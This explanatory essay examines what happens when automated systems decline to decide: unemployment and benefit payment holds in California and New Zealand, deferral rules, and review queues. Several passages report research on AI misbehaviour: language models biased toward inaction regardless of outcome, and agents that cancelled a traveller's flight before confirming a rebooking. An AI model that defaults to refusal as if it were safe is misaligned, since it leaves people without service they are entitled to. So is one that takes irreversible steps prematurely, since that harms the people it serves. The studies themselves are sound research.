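# Safe defaults when declining to act is itself harmful

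## What a safe default is, and when doing nothing is not one

A safe default is an outcome that designers choose in advance for cases an automated system cannot settle, expecting it to do no serious harm. The idea comes from engineering, where the usual fallback is to stop, since a stopped machine rarely hurts anyone. Public agencies, hospitals, robotaxi operators and chatbot companies have since begun using software to help make decisions about people, and they have often kept the same fallback. Software that cannot classify a case refuses it, pauses it or passes it to staff. When someone depends on the service for an income, health insurance or an ambulance, the pause harms them.

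### One form, three fallbacks

Suppose a woman has drawn unemployment benefits for some months and sends in her renewal form. She worked a single day as a television extra and did not think to list it. The employer's wage report includes that day, the software cannot reconcile the two records, and the case stays undecided. (The slip is a real one: Elijah Isaac, a Californian whom the state ruled temporarily ineligible over just such a day, appears in KTVU's *California EDD can't freeze unemployment checks, must 'pay now' during eligibility investigations*.)

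Her payments may now stop until somebody settles the question. Food assistance in Alabama follows this pattern at renewal. The state's Department of Human Resources (DHR) forbids its county offices to continue benefits past the end of the approved period unless they have recertified the household, so benefits can end without any official finding the household ineligible.

Another possible default is to continue a person's payments until her case is decided. For Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, the federal regulation in FindLaw's *§ 42.435.930 Furnishing Medicaid* requires a state to keep covering eligible people until it finds them ineligible. The state may not use its own administrative procedures as an excuse for delay. Under the rule for children's health insurance in eCFR's *§ 457.1170 Program specific review process* (2024), if a state fails to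 decide a renewal on time, the family must have the chance to stay enrolled while that failure is reviewed.

Payments may also continue for a limited time, under review. Under Washington State's *WAC 192-100-070*, conditional unemployment payments begin in the first week the department detects a problem, once it has given the claimant adequate notice, and end when it decides whether she is eligible. The claimant keeps the money only if the department finds that she was eligible for those weeks.

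These are three very different months for her, and a single log entry would fit them all: the system declined to decide.

We therefore need separate terms for what the software does and what the claimant gets. *Abstention* means that a system refuses a case, pauses it or passes it on instead of deciding it. *Deferral* is abstention that sends the case to a human reviewer. The *default* is the outcome if nobody decides, or if a deadline passes first. *Interim treatment* is what the claimant receives while the case is undecided.

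A default and interim treatment are easy to confuse. *Unemployment Determinations and Eligibility*, guidance from California's Employment Development Department (EDD), has an example of each. A claimant who gets an online questionnaire has three days to open an account and seven more to answer. If she responds neither to the questionnaire nor to the paper form that may follow, the department's default is to decide on the information it has, and it may delay or deny her payments. As interim treatment, the department may pay her conditionally while it investigates, if the question about her eligibility has held up her payments for more than two weeks and she has already received at least one.

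Either way, the agency can make two kinds of error. It makes a *wrongful stop* when it denies, suspends or ends a service for someone entitled to it, and a *wrongful grant* when it provides a service or payment to someone not entitled to it.

| Fallback | If she is entitled | If she is not entitled |
|---|---|---|
| Payment stops | Wrongful stop, for as long as the case waits | No error |
| Payment continues | No error | Wrongful grant, until somebody decides |
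| Payment continues under review | No error | Wrongful grant, which she may have to repay |

An entitled claimant on hold suffers a wrongful stop even though nobody ever ruled against her. Statistics that count only decisions will miss it.

Until July 2021, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) put a claim on hold whenever it flagged a question about eligibility, even if it was already paying that claim. On July 17, according to KQED's *Still Waiting for Unemployment?*, 1,096,837 claims were pending. The department changed its default that month when it settled a class action by agreeing to pay people during the investigation if they had already received a week of benefits and had then waited two weeks. Katrina Aulaumea-Bullis, one of those people, told KTVU that she had been waiting since February and had never learned what was wrong with her form. She and her wife had left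 their apartment because they could not afford it. The settlement brought her $5,600 for 13 weeks, with another 12 weeks still to come.

Continuing to pay can also harm claimants, because they may have to repay benefits they were wrongly granted. During the pandemic, the EDD dropped some of its eligibility checks to handle the surge in claims. CBS News reported, citing a state audit, that up to 4.1 million claimants might have to repay some or all of their benefits, some of them through no fault of their own. The 2021 terms reduce this harm by allowing the EDD to waive repayment for claimants in financial hardship who committed no fraud and were not at fault.

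### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

*Fail-safe* design makes a system enter a harmless state when it fails. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the concept to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century, where a broken wire or a failed relay made the signal show "stop". Train brakes work the same way. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a hose bursts, the pressure falls and every car brakes with air from its own tank. Nobody has to diagnose the fault first, because a stationary train is nearly always safer than a moving one with unknown damage.

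An aircraft over the ocean has no safe state to fall back on, because switching everything off would make it crash. Designers therefore duplicate the critical parts (engines with separate fuel feeds, hydraulic systems, flight computers) so that one can fail and the aircraft still reaches a runway. This is *fail-operational* design, which keeps the essential service going after a failure because stopping is dangerous.

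The train and the aircraft differ in whether a harmless state exists and whether the system can reach it in time. According to Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time computing, held that a fail-safe system must detect its failures, then identify a safe state and reach it quickly. Kopetz also pointed out that the safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. In the case of the renewal form, the controlled object is a household's income, so the household may be unable to pay its rent even though the software that left the form undecided is idle.

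Stolte and colleagues turn the idea into a classification. For a given combination of faults $f$, they define a system's operability as

$$o(f)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{safe state, function still provided}\\ 0 & \text{safe state, function not provided}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where a safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A system with $o(f)=0$ is fail-safe, and one with $o(f)=-1$ is fail-unsafe. When $o(f)=1$, they compare the performance still available with the normal level, and call the system fail-operational if it matches that level and fail-degraded if it falls short. Kopetz's usage is looser and lets any minimal level of service count as fail-operational. That is probably the more useful sense for public services, where few people expect the fallback to be as good as the ordinary process.

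On this scheme, stopping a payment scores 0 only if going unpaid poses no unreasonable risk to the claimant. Otherwise it scores −1, even if the shutdown is orderly. ISO 26262, the automotive standard behind several of these definitions, counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm, so a benefits agency has to broaden that definition to include harms such as losing an apartment.

One of their worked examples carries over almost directly. Two motors steer a car. When one develops a fault it goes limp, which is a fail-safe response for that motor, but the car is safe only if the other motor can steer alone. Deferral has the same structure. Software that hands over a case has gone limp in an orderly way, and the claimant is safe only if human reviewers can take the load, which depends on the arithmetic of queues. (A driverless car that pulls over likewise relies on the traffic around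 it to adapt.)

### Why doing nothing looks safe to a designer

This is partly because many safety rules are prohibitions, and a system that does nothing breaks none of them. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that refusal is always compatible with the short list of things Claude must never do, but may still conflict with Claude's other priorities. They add that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". A system that stays silent does, however, break a duty to provide something.

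Psychologists have also documented since about 1990 that people judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from a failure to act. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this omission bias in eight language models, using pairs of scenarios that keep the outcomes the same but swap the default. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version the friend waits for the driver's instruction, so answering "no" leaves the deer in pain. In the second the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects, so "no" leaves it dead. A model that answers "no" to both shows a bias toward inaction regardless of the outcome.

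The eight models did this in 6.3% to 55% of the scenarios. Those figures overstate the general tendency, because the researchers kept only the 218 scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average was about 30% on those scenarios and about 17% in random draws from the full pool. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it also had the highest rate of the opposite bias, answering "yes" to both versions 22.7% of the time.

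The same test can be applied to an agency by asking its staff whether they will release the woman's payment, and then whether they will halt it. If they answer "no" both times, nobody has formed a view about her, and the default determines whether she is paid.

The harm from a wrongful stop is also harder to see. A wrongful grant leaves a record with an amount, a date and an account number, while the harm from a wrongful stop spreads over many people, arrives months later and shows up in someone else's records. *Social Security Disability* (2020), a study by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, gives an idea of how much can go unseen. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2019, 109,725 people died while waiting for a final decision on an appeal over disability benefits, about 1.2% of those who appealed. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 went bankrupt while waiting. GAO had to match the benefit agency's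 case data against a separate file of deaths and bankruptcy court records to find this out.

These numbers do not show that waiting killed anyone. GAO cautioned that the deaths and bankruptcies may have been unrelated to the claimed disability. Applicants from the years with the longest waits died at a higher rate before their decision, but more people would die during a longer wait even if waiting did no harm. The median wait was 839 days for claims filed in 2015. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports the agency's October 2026 announcement that average processing time at the initial stage, before any appeal, had fallen by 40 days, or 17%, since fiscal 2024. That implies the average is still roughly 195 days.

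KQED reported that California's EDD call centre received 3,037,306 calls in about a week of July 2021, and staff answered 248,165 of them. Daniela Urban, whose Center for Workers' Rights brought the class action, blamed the payment stops for much of the call volume and much of the backlog. If she was right, stopping payments as a precaution added to the delays that made it harmful.

### What a pause is good for

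Abstaining can still be the right choice, because a confident wrong action can do far more damage than a delay, and some actions can't be undone. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 frontier models as agents, which can use tools to carry out tasks. Each of the 263 tasks came in two versions, one that the agent should complete and one with a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that should make it refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models did so in fewer than half.

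In one failure, agents had orders to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. They cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported the problem, which left the traveller with neither flight. Asking a question at the start would have taken about a minute. Stopping was no longer harmless once the agents had cancelled, so the timing of a pause matters as much as the willingness to make one.

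A system can also improve its answers by declining some cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) treats this as well established for software that advises people, and *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes the tradeoff as higher accuracy at lower coverage, the share of cases the system answers. This is often worthwhile for advice, because a person who gets none can still use her own judgment. But in a benefits office, the unanswered cases may be people without money, and the accuracy figure doesn't count them. *Designing for Doubt* reserves abstention for specific moments when going ahead without grounding would be dangerous, and rejects a general slowdown.

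The case for pausing is strongest when the harm from waiting is small and reversible and the harm from acting is large and irreversible. If somebody changes the bank account on a claim the evening before payday, holding the payment for a day to confirm the change does the claimant little harm, whereas money sent to a thief may never be recovered. The hold keeps both options open, but it would not if it lasted five months.

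### What makes waiting harmful

Some of the difference is legal. If an agency has a legal duty to serve people, failing to decide can itself breach that duty, whereas a shop that turns a customer away usually has no comparable duty. The EDD had two weeks to determine eligibility, but KTVU reported that, by the agency's own count in late June 2021, about 120,000 people with continuing claims had been waiting more than 21 days.

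A person's condition may also get worse while their case is on hold, as when an illness goes untreated or rent goes unpaid. Paying the arrears later reverses only the missed payments, though designers may regard the whole suspension as reversible because the agency can always do this. Aulaumea-Bullis began to get her money back in July, but that did not undo the move.

Delaying a decision past a deadline has the same effect as making one. If benefits end on the last day of the month, a household whose form is still undecided loses them the next day, just as it would if the form had been refused. USDA's *SNAP Recertification Toolkit* (2018), federal guidance on food assistance, describes many households whose cases close automatically because they took no action, and who reapply within 30 days. This suggests that a fair number of them were eligible all along. They lose benefits in the gap,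 and staff have to process their cases again.

Whether doing nothing is safe also depends on whether the person can go elsewhere. A traveller whose booking agent gives up can call the airline, but only one department pays unemployment insurance in California. Urban told KQED that claimants with a stop on their account could not get benefits whatever they did, because the department had not told them what it needed. Abdulkarim Adam, a laid-off bus driver, had received benefits regularly until he had to renew his claim after a year. The claim had been pending since March 2021, and he called every day. Once he dialled the line for employers by accident and somebody answered. He asked to be transferred to anyone who could move his case from pending to payment, and was told no.

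## When to hand a case to a person

Software that can pass cases to staff needs a rule for choosing which ones. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise characters, gave the standard rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). It puts a price on each outcome. A wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs a fixed amount $c$, whatever the case. If the software's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving that answer costs $1-p$ on average, so the software should abstain whenever

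$$1-p>c.$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the rule with a penalty of $c=0.2$ for abstaining. Applied to benefit renewals, software would approve any claimant whose probability of being eligible is above 80%, refuse any below 20%, and abstain in between. If the penalty were 0.5 or more, the software would never abstain, because the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

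The two kinds of error need not be equally harmful. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states the rule more generally, as abstaining when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining. An agency that considers a wrongful stop worse than a wrongful grant can therefore demand more certainty before it refuses someone than before it approves them.

All of this relies on the probabilities being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The fixed $c$ is a bigger problem for a public service, because it has to stand for everything that happens after the software abstains, including the reviewer's mistakes and the claimant's wait, both of which vary.

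### The reviewer can be wrong too

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for abstaining with the reviewer's expected loss, and called the approach *learning to defer*. Their example is software that looks for melanoma and does badly on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the software should answer despite its uncertainty. They proved that learning to defer reduces to a fixed penalty when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

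By the same argument, if a doctor is biased against some group of patients, less biased software should defer fewer of that group's cases to that doctor. Madras and colleagues tested their method on simulated reviewers (one accurate, one strongly biased, one inconsistent), because records of real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the exact rule for when all errors cost the same. For a case with features $x$, true answer $Y$ and reviewer's answer $M$, the software should defer if

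$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\;P(M=Y\mid x).$$

The left side is the chance that the software's best answer is correct, and the right side is the chance that the reviewer's is. Software that is 85% likely to be correct should defer to reviewers who get such cases right 90% of the time, but should decide the case itself if they get only 80% right. A review also takes staff time. If the time for one review counts as a tenth of an error, the 90% reviewers are no longer worth calling, because over 100 cases they would prevent 5 errors but use staff time equivalent to 10.

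Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the software and its deferral rule together. Suppose reviewers are perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. Simple software trained alone is fitted to both groups and may handle neither well. If it is trained alongside the deferral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group, where the reviewers need help.

Even a good estimate of a reviewer's accuracy goes out of date during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a mammography study in which radiologists' recall, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. On recall alone, software that catches 72% of cancers should hand over scans at the start of that session and keep them at the end. Every deferral also adds to the workload that tires the reviewer.

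### Why a fixed cost fails in a busy office

Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and its staff can complete 100 reviews. That figure is its *review capacity*. If deferred cases arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the simplest model of a single queue gives

$$\text{average time in the system}=\frac{1}{\text{capacity}-\text{arrivals}},$$

where arrivals are the deferred cases per day and the time, in working days, includes the review itself. Multiplying it by daily arrivals gives the *backlog*, the number of deferred cases that staff have yet to complete.

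| Share deferred | Deferred per day | Average time in system | Average backlog | Total delay from one extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 0.05 days | 4 | 0.25 days |
| 9.5% | 95 | 0.2 days | 19 | 4 days |
| 9.9% | 99 | 1 day | 99 | 100 days |
| 12% | 120 | Keeps rising | Grows by 20 a day | No limit |

At 8%, a claimant waits about 24 minutes, assuming an eight-hour working day. At 12%, the average wait keeps growing because 20 more cases arrive each day than staff can finish. After 20 working days, the backlog is 400 cases and a new case waits four working days. After 250 working days, roughly a year, the backlog is 5,000 cases and a new case waits 50 working days.

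The last column shows why the penalty for deferring a case cannot be a constant. It gives the total delay that one more deferred case causes, which is capacity divided by the square of the spare capacity. At 9.9% this is 100 days. The person concerned waits one day, and the people behind them in the queue wait the other 99 between them. An office that had measured this delay in a quiet month, at 8%, would now be underestimating it by a factor of 400.

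Real offices can pay overtime or borrow staff, but their queues are also less regular than this one, which often makes things worse because renewals tend to fall due in batches. Since the curve is so steep near capacity, a small error in forecasting the deferral rate can determine whether the queue is stable. Such forecasts do go wrong, as New Zealand's did for its annual benefit checks.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

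Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, put the queue inside the deferral rule. Their model, published in October 2026 by a group at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has a language model answering a stream of questions and a pool of experts who can take over. In each round at most one question arrives. The system knows how confident the language model is and how many cases are waiting, and it either accepts the answer or defers the question. With $b$ cases already waiting, a round costs

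$$b\,c_{\text{hold}}+\begin{cases}c_{\text{exp}} & \text{if the system defers}\\ c_e & \text{if it accepts a wrong answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system incurs a penalty of $c_{\text{hold}}$ for each waiting case in each round, $c_{\text{exp}}$ for each review it requests, and $c_e$ for each wrong answer it lets through. When the run ends, it also incurs the holding penalty for clearing the cases left in the queue.

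Let $h$ be the language model's accuracy at its current level of confidence. The best policy in round $t$ is to defer only if

$$c_e(1-h)>M_t(b).$$

The left side is the expected cost of letting the answer through. On the right, $M_t(b)$ is the marginal cost of deferral: the price of the review plus the expected rise in all later costs from having one more case in the queue. The researchers calculate it by working backwards from the final round. Rearranging gives an accuracy threshold,

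$$\tau_t(b)=1-\frac{M_t(b)}{c_e},$$

and the system defers whenever $h$ falls below it. A longer backlog raises the marginal cost and lowers the threshold, so the system accepts answers that it would have sent to an expert on a quieter day. Once the queue is full, it cannot defer at all.

In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The queue held eight cases, and the experts had a 35% chance of completing one in any round. If they had cleared every case at once, each additional review would have added a penalty of 0.25, and the policy would have been Chow's rule with a threshold of 75%. At the slower speed, the highest possible threshold is about 69% by a formula in the paper, even with no cases waiting. An answer with a 72% chance of being right would therefore go to an expert if reviews were immediate, but would be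 sent without review at the slower speed.

In one test, Saketos and colleagues had small Qwen language models answer each of 187,005 multiple-choice questions 20 times, and measured confidence by how many of the answers agreed. The questions came mainly from medical entrance and professional exams. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy barely changed with agreement until all 20 answers matched, and even then it was only 79%.

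The researchers then compared policies by how much more total penalty each incurred than an ideal policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so the figures below, for 100,000 questions with Qwen3-4B, can be read as numbers of wrong answers. Two of the policies had two variants.

| How the policy estimates accuracy | Does it take the backlog into account? | Extra cost |
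|---|---|---|
| Cautiously, from completed reviews | Yes | 40 or 100 |
| From the plain average of completed reviews | Yes | 2,237 |
| By treating agreement as accuracy | Yes | 2,579 |
| Cautiously, from completed reviews | Only when the queue is full | 5,248 or 7,611 |

Ignoring the queue added more cost than any other mistake, but the amount depended on how busy the experts were. When they had only a 20% chance of completing a case in each round, the policies that ignored the queue kept it full 41% to 56% of the time, and their extra cost was more than 200 times that of the best policy. When every review was immediate, the better variant of each cautious policy had exactly the same extra cost.

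### Learning only from the cases that people check

An agency finds out whether its software was right to approve a renewal only if somebody checks. Saketos and colleagues build this *selective feedback* into their model, where there is no feedback on whether an accepted answer was correct, and feedback on a deferred one comes only after an expert has reached the case.

This can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the first three answers that experts check at some confidence level all happen to be right. A policy that relies on the plain average then estimates accuracy at 100% and stops deferring cases at that level, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. The size of the resulting loss depends largely on luck. Over 100 runs with a smaller language model on a set of competition maths problems, the extra loss from the plain-average policy ranged from 11 to 10,658.

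The cautious policies instead use a deliberately low estimate of the language model's accuracy. They start by assuming that the model is always wrong, at every confidence level, and raise the estimate as reviews come back. They therefore defer many cases to people at first, although the backlog still limits how many. An agency could get similar evidence by auditing a random sample of the cases its software decided alone.

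The experts in this model are always right. In the medical test no doctor took part, and the exam's answer key played the expert. Real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces the benefit of deferring. If they are right with probability $q$, the comparison becomes

$$c_e(q-h)>M_t(b).$$

Suppose $c_e=1$, a language model is right 60% of the time, and consulting an expert has a marginal cost of 0.35. Perfect experts are worth consulting because they reduce expected error by 0.4. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time reduce it by only 0.3, so the system should keep the case. The reviewers' errors would also contaminate the feedback the system uses to estimate accuracy.

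### When a provisional decision stands

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies deferral to a team of social media reviewers with a backlog. It cites Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. In the paper's model, software immediately keeps or removes each new post, and that provisional decision stands while the post waits for review, so waiting does no harm if the decision was right.

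Their rule compares the harm that a review could prevent with the congestion it would cause. The software sends a post of type $k$ to review if

$$\beta\, r_k\,\ell_k\ge Q_k(t),$$

where $r_k$ is the expected harm per period from the better of the two provisional decisions, $\ell_k$ is the number of periods for which people view such posts, $Q_k(t)$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. With a single type of post, a lifetime of 100 periods and the value of $\beta$ that the paper recommends (0.1 in this case), an expected harm of 0.5 per period gives a limit of 5. The software defers a new post if five or fewer are waiting and otherwise lets its own decision stand.

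Lykouris and Weng prove that reviewing no posts and reviewing every post both do badly. In their example, one post arrives on a platform each period, and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. Without review, the software's errors last for the whole life of each post. If every post goes to review, the queue grows steadily until reviewers are reaching posts that people have stopped viewing. In both cases the avoidable loss grows in proportion to a post's lifetime, while under their rule it grows only with the square root of that lifetime. A fixed threshold does no better in the worst case, where every post falls just outside it and none are reviewed.

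They also question the habit of sending reviewers the borderline cases. Reviewers can learn more from a type of post that is harmless on average but varies a great deal than from a borderline type whose posts are all much alike. For a benefits office, this suggests reserving staff time for cases where facts missing from the file could change the answer and a wrong answer would do a lot of harm.

Selective feedback is a problem here too. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of all text posts are harmful and text posts fill the queue. Videos arrive later, and 95% of them are harmful. Because reviewers always turn to the longer queue, they almost certainly never see a video, so the software has no data on videos and leaves all of them up. Lykouris and Weng fix this by having the software pick one post at a time for the information it would provide, which reviewers then take first.

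Both models assume perfect reviewers. The KTH version is closer to an ordinary office in one respect, because the software doesn't control the order in which staff work through their cases. But it applies the same waiting penalty to every case, while Lykouris and Weng derive the penalty from the decision in force during the wait. Their approach fits public services better, because it matters a great deal there whether somebody is being paid in the meantime.

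### What people receive while they wait

Neither model was designed for benefits, but the calculation carries over easily. Let $p$ be the share of pending cases in which the person is eligible, $s$ the harm from one day of a wrongful stop, and $g$ the harm from one day of a wrongful grant. Stopping payment in every pending case costs $ps$ per case per day. Continuing to pay costs $(1-p)g$. Stopping is therefore better only if

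$$(1-p)\,g>p\,s,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{g}{s}>\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 95% of pending cases are eligible, the right-hand side is $0.95/0.05=19$, so stopping is better only when a wrongful grant does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. The threshold is 1 if half are eligible, 4 if 80% are, and 99 if 99% are.

For ordinary income support, the loss from a wrong payment is unlikely to reach 19 times the loss from a wrong hold. If the agency wrongly pays a week's benefit, the public loses whatever the agency can't recover, while a claimant whose benefit is wrongly withheld goes without the same sum until the hold ends and bears any late fees or eviction that follows. The ratio can be much higher for a one-day hold on a claim whose bank details changed just before payday.

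The answer depends on $p$, which agencies can easily get wrong by using a figure for the whole caseload. The figure has to describe the pending cases, which may be very different. Far fewer than 95% of the people flagged by a good fraud detector are eligible, whereas a bad detector flags mostly eligible people. An agency that pays everyone while they wait may also attract more ineligible claims, which would lower $p$ over time. If it later demands the money back, the resulting hardship should be counted in $g$.

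The formula treats every day of waiting as equally harmful, but savings may cover the first missed week and not the eighth. As $s$ rises, a wrongful grant has to do more harm before stopping is the better choice. So a hold that made sense for a day may be indefensible after a month, even though nobody has learned anything new about the case.

The harm done by each deferral also depends on whether the office keeps paying people while their cases are pending. In the queue at 9.9%, 99 cases are pending and 95% of them are eligible. At any moment, about 94 people are wrongly cut off if payments stop, while about five are wrongly paid if payments continue. One more deferral adds 100 days of delay, which on average means 95 days of wrongful stops if the office stops payment, or five days of wrongful grants if it continues. If a day of either does equal harm, a deferral does 19 times as much harm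 in the office that stops payment.

In KTH simulations on artificial data, Saketos and colleagues raised the holding cost a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5. Their policy then deferred 23% of questions instead of 50%, and the share of correct answers fell from 91% to 81%. An agency that makes waiting less harmful, for instance by continuing payments, can let its staff check more cases and make fewer mistakes. If it stops payments, each check does more harm, and the agency has to choose between long holds and more unchecked decisions by software.

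### Who gets deferred

Average waiting times can hide large differences between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how these could arise in lending. Groups with a history of exclusion from credit often have thin or patchy records, so software's predictions about them are less certain. Even a neutral uncertainty threshold then sends more of their applications to manual review, where they wait longer and the result depends more on which loan officer handles them. Two equally creditworthy people may go through different procedures because the software had less data on one person's group.

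The paper argues that this disadvantage can count as discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. It favors showing the loan officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, but concedes that nobody yet knows whether this improves decisions. Its two case studies, on credit and reoffending, are legal analyses of hypothetical software, so they do not show how large the differences are in practice.

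*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports abstention rates for software that predicts how pupils will answer maths questions and abstains about 20% of the time. The rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%. Age made more difference. The software abstained on 15% to 18% of predictions for pupils in Years 5 to 8, and on 22% to 29% for those in Years 9 to 11. The paper attributes this to older pupils getting harder questions and does not treat it as unfair.

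Deferring difficult cases more often is reasonable when abstaining means leaving a prediction blank. It is harder to justify in a benefits office, where deferral can delay a payment. People with irregular earnings or several employers probably do have more difficult cases, but they still have to pay rent while they wait.

Abstention can also leave some groups with worse decisions in the cases the software keeps. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let software abstain on its least confident predictions in five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose in all five, but the gains went mostly to groups that were already doing well. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half of the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst.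 In a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell because the software was most confident where it was wrong.

One of the datasets, in which the software had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, shows how this happens. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so software can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. A confidence threshold does not help these patients, since the software may be confidently wrong and never defer their cases. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the software to be about equally accurate across groups, which requires knowing each patient's group during training.

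Another remedy is to abstain on predictions that look unfair as well as on uncertain ones. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tests this on data about reoffending in Wisconsin. Gaps in error rates between demographic groups narrowed further when the software treated every prediction that fitted a wider pattern of discrimination as unfair, without requiring evidence from similar individual cases. But the method passes suspect predictions to a human reviewer, so the people it protects from a biased decision may wait longest for an answer, and go without money for longer if payments stop during review.

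## New Zealand's annual benefit checks

Between March and August 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) stopped payments to thousands of people who had answered its questions on time. It had just begun checking the circumstances of about 330,000 clients a year. Software handled the simple answers, but staff fell behind on the rest, and payments stopped while those answers sat in the queue.

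The *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025*, in force since 2 March 2026, requires the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) to check at least once every 52 weeks that people on certain benefits are still eligible and getting the right amount. These benefits include the Supported Living Payment (for carers and for people whose health or disability severely limits their work), the Accommodation Supplement, which helps with housing costs, and the Disability Allowance. Parliament gave the bill its first and second readings on 22 May 2025, the day it was introduced, and passed it on 24 June. The bill skipped the select committee stage, at which the public can usually comment.

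The policy began as a way to save money. The government had decided to count boarders' rent contributions when setting housing support, so MSD had to start asking clients whether they had boarders. *Decisions for implementing the Budget 2024 cost-savings initiative* (Office of the Minister for Social Development and Employment, 2025) estimated that the reviews would save $247 million over five years, on top of $151 million over four years from the boarder rule (these and later amounts are in New Zealand dollars). The paper proposed automated decisions so that the checks would not add heavily to frontline staff's work. It also asked for part of the savings to fund more staff and new computer systems.

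### The design table and its missing row

An appendix to that paper, MSD's *Mandatory Reviews*, describes what a client might do and what happens as a result. The details vary slightly between benefits, but the pattern is the same.

| What the client does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Confirms that nothing has changed | Payment continues at the same rate, normally without staff, and the review date resets |
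| Reports a change | A staff member acts on the change |
| Does not respond | Payment stops automatically at the review date |
| Contacts MSD and cannot finish in time | A staff member decides whether to extend the date by up to 20 working days or exempt the client |

Clients get at least 20 working days' notice. Suppose a carer reports ten days into that period that her rent has gone up, and her form is still waiting for a staff member on the review date. None of the four rows fully covers her case. Her payment should not stop under the third row, because she has responded, but the second row sets no deadline for staff and doesn't specify how to treat her case in the meantime. MSD suspended payments to many people in her position.

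The Act has a similar gap, because clients must answer before the date by which MSD must finish the review. Someone who answers on the last permitted day is on time but leaves the ministry no working days to read the form. An extension can't help them, since extensions are for people who contact MSD before the deadline with a good reason for being unable to supply the information. MSD may skip a review if the computer system used for it breaks down during the final 20 working days, but there is no similar exception for a staff shortage.

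The Act probably did not allow these suspensions. MSD's duty to suspend arises when "the beneficiary fails to comply" with a request for information, and the carer has complied. Her review is still unfinished, though, because under Work and Income's *Mandatory Review for Supported Living Payment*, the manual for the ministry's frontline staff, a review is complete only when MSD has made a decision. If the software checked for finished reviews instead of received answers, it would have treated her like someone who never replied.

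Under the same manual, when a client's Supported Living Payment is suspended for lack of a response, all their other assistance stops too, apart from a few payments for children. Someone could therefore lose nearly all their income because of an unread note about rent.

MSD had some warning. It already sent similar forms before the Act, and in May 2025, eight days before the bill reached Parliament, a member of the public asked about people who had lost payments after returning theirs on time. MSD replied on 12 June, 12 days before the bill's final vote, that it had no tracking system to confirm whether forms had come back and no official advice on preventing such suspensions (*Official Information Act request*, 2025).

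MSD also did little to test the design. In the *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2025) that accompanied the bill, it answered "no" when asked about external consultation and whether it had otherwise tested that the provisions were workable and complete. It had done high-level business and risk analysis and modelled the process. It had also consulted the Privacy Commissioner, who expected human oversight wherever an inaccurate decision might affect someone's benefit. The design put people in charge of changes, but it let software stop payments, and cancel them eight weeks later, if there was no response on record.

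### How the backlog formed

MSD had expected about a third of respondents to report a change. According to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), about 80% did. The number of cases needing staff, per response, was therefore higher than planned by a factor of

$$\frac{0.80}{0.33}\approx 2.4.$$

By September the ministry had carried out about 137,000 reviews. If every client had responded, about 46,000 of the reviews would have gone to staff at the forecast rate, and about 110,000 at the actual rate.

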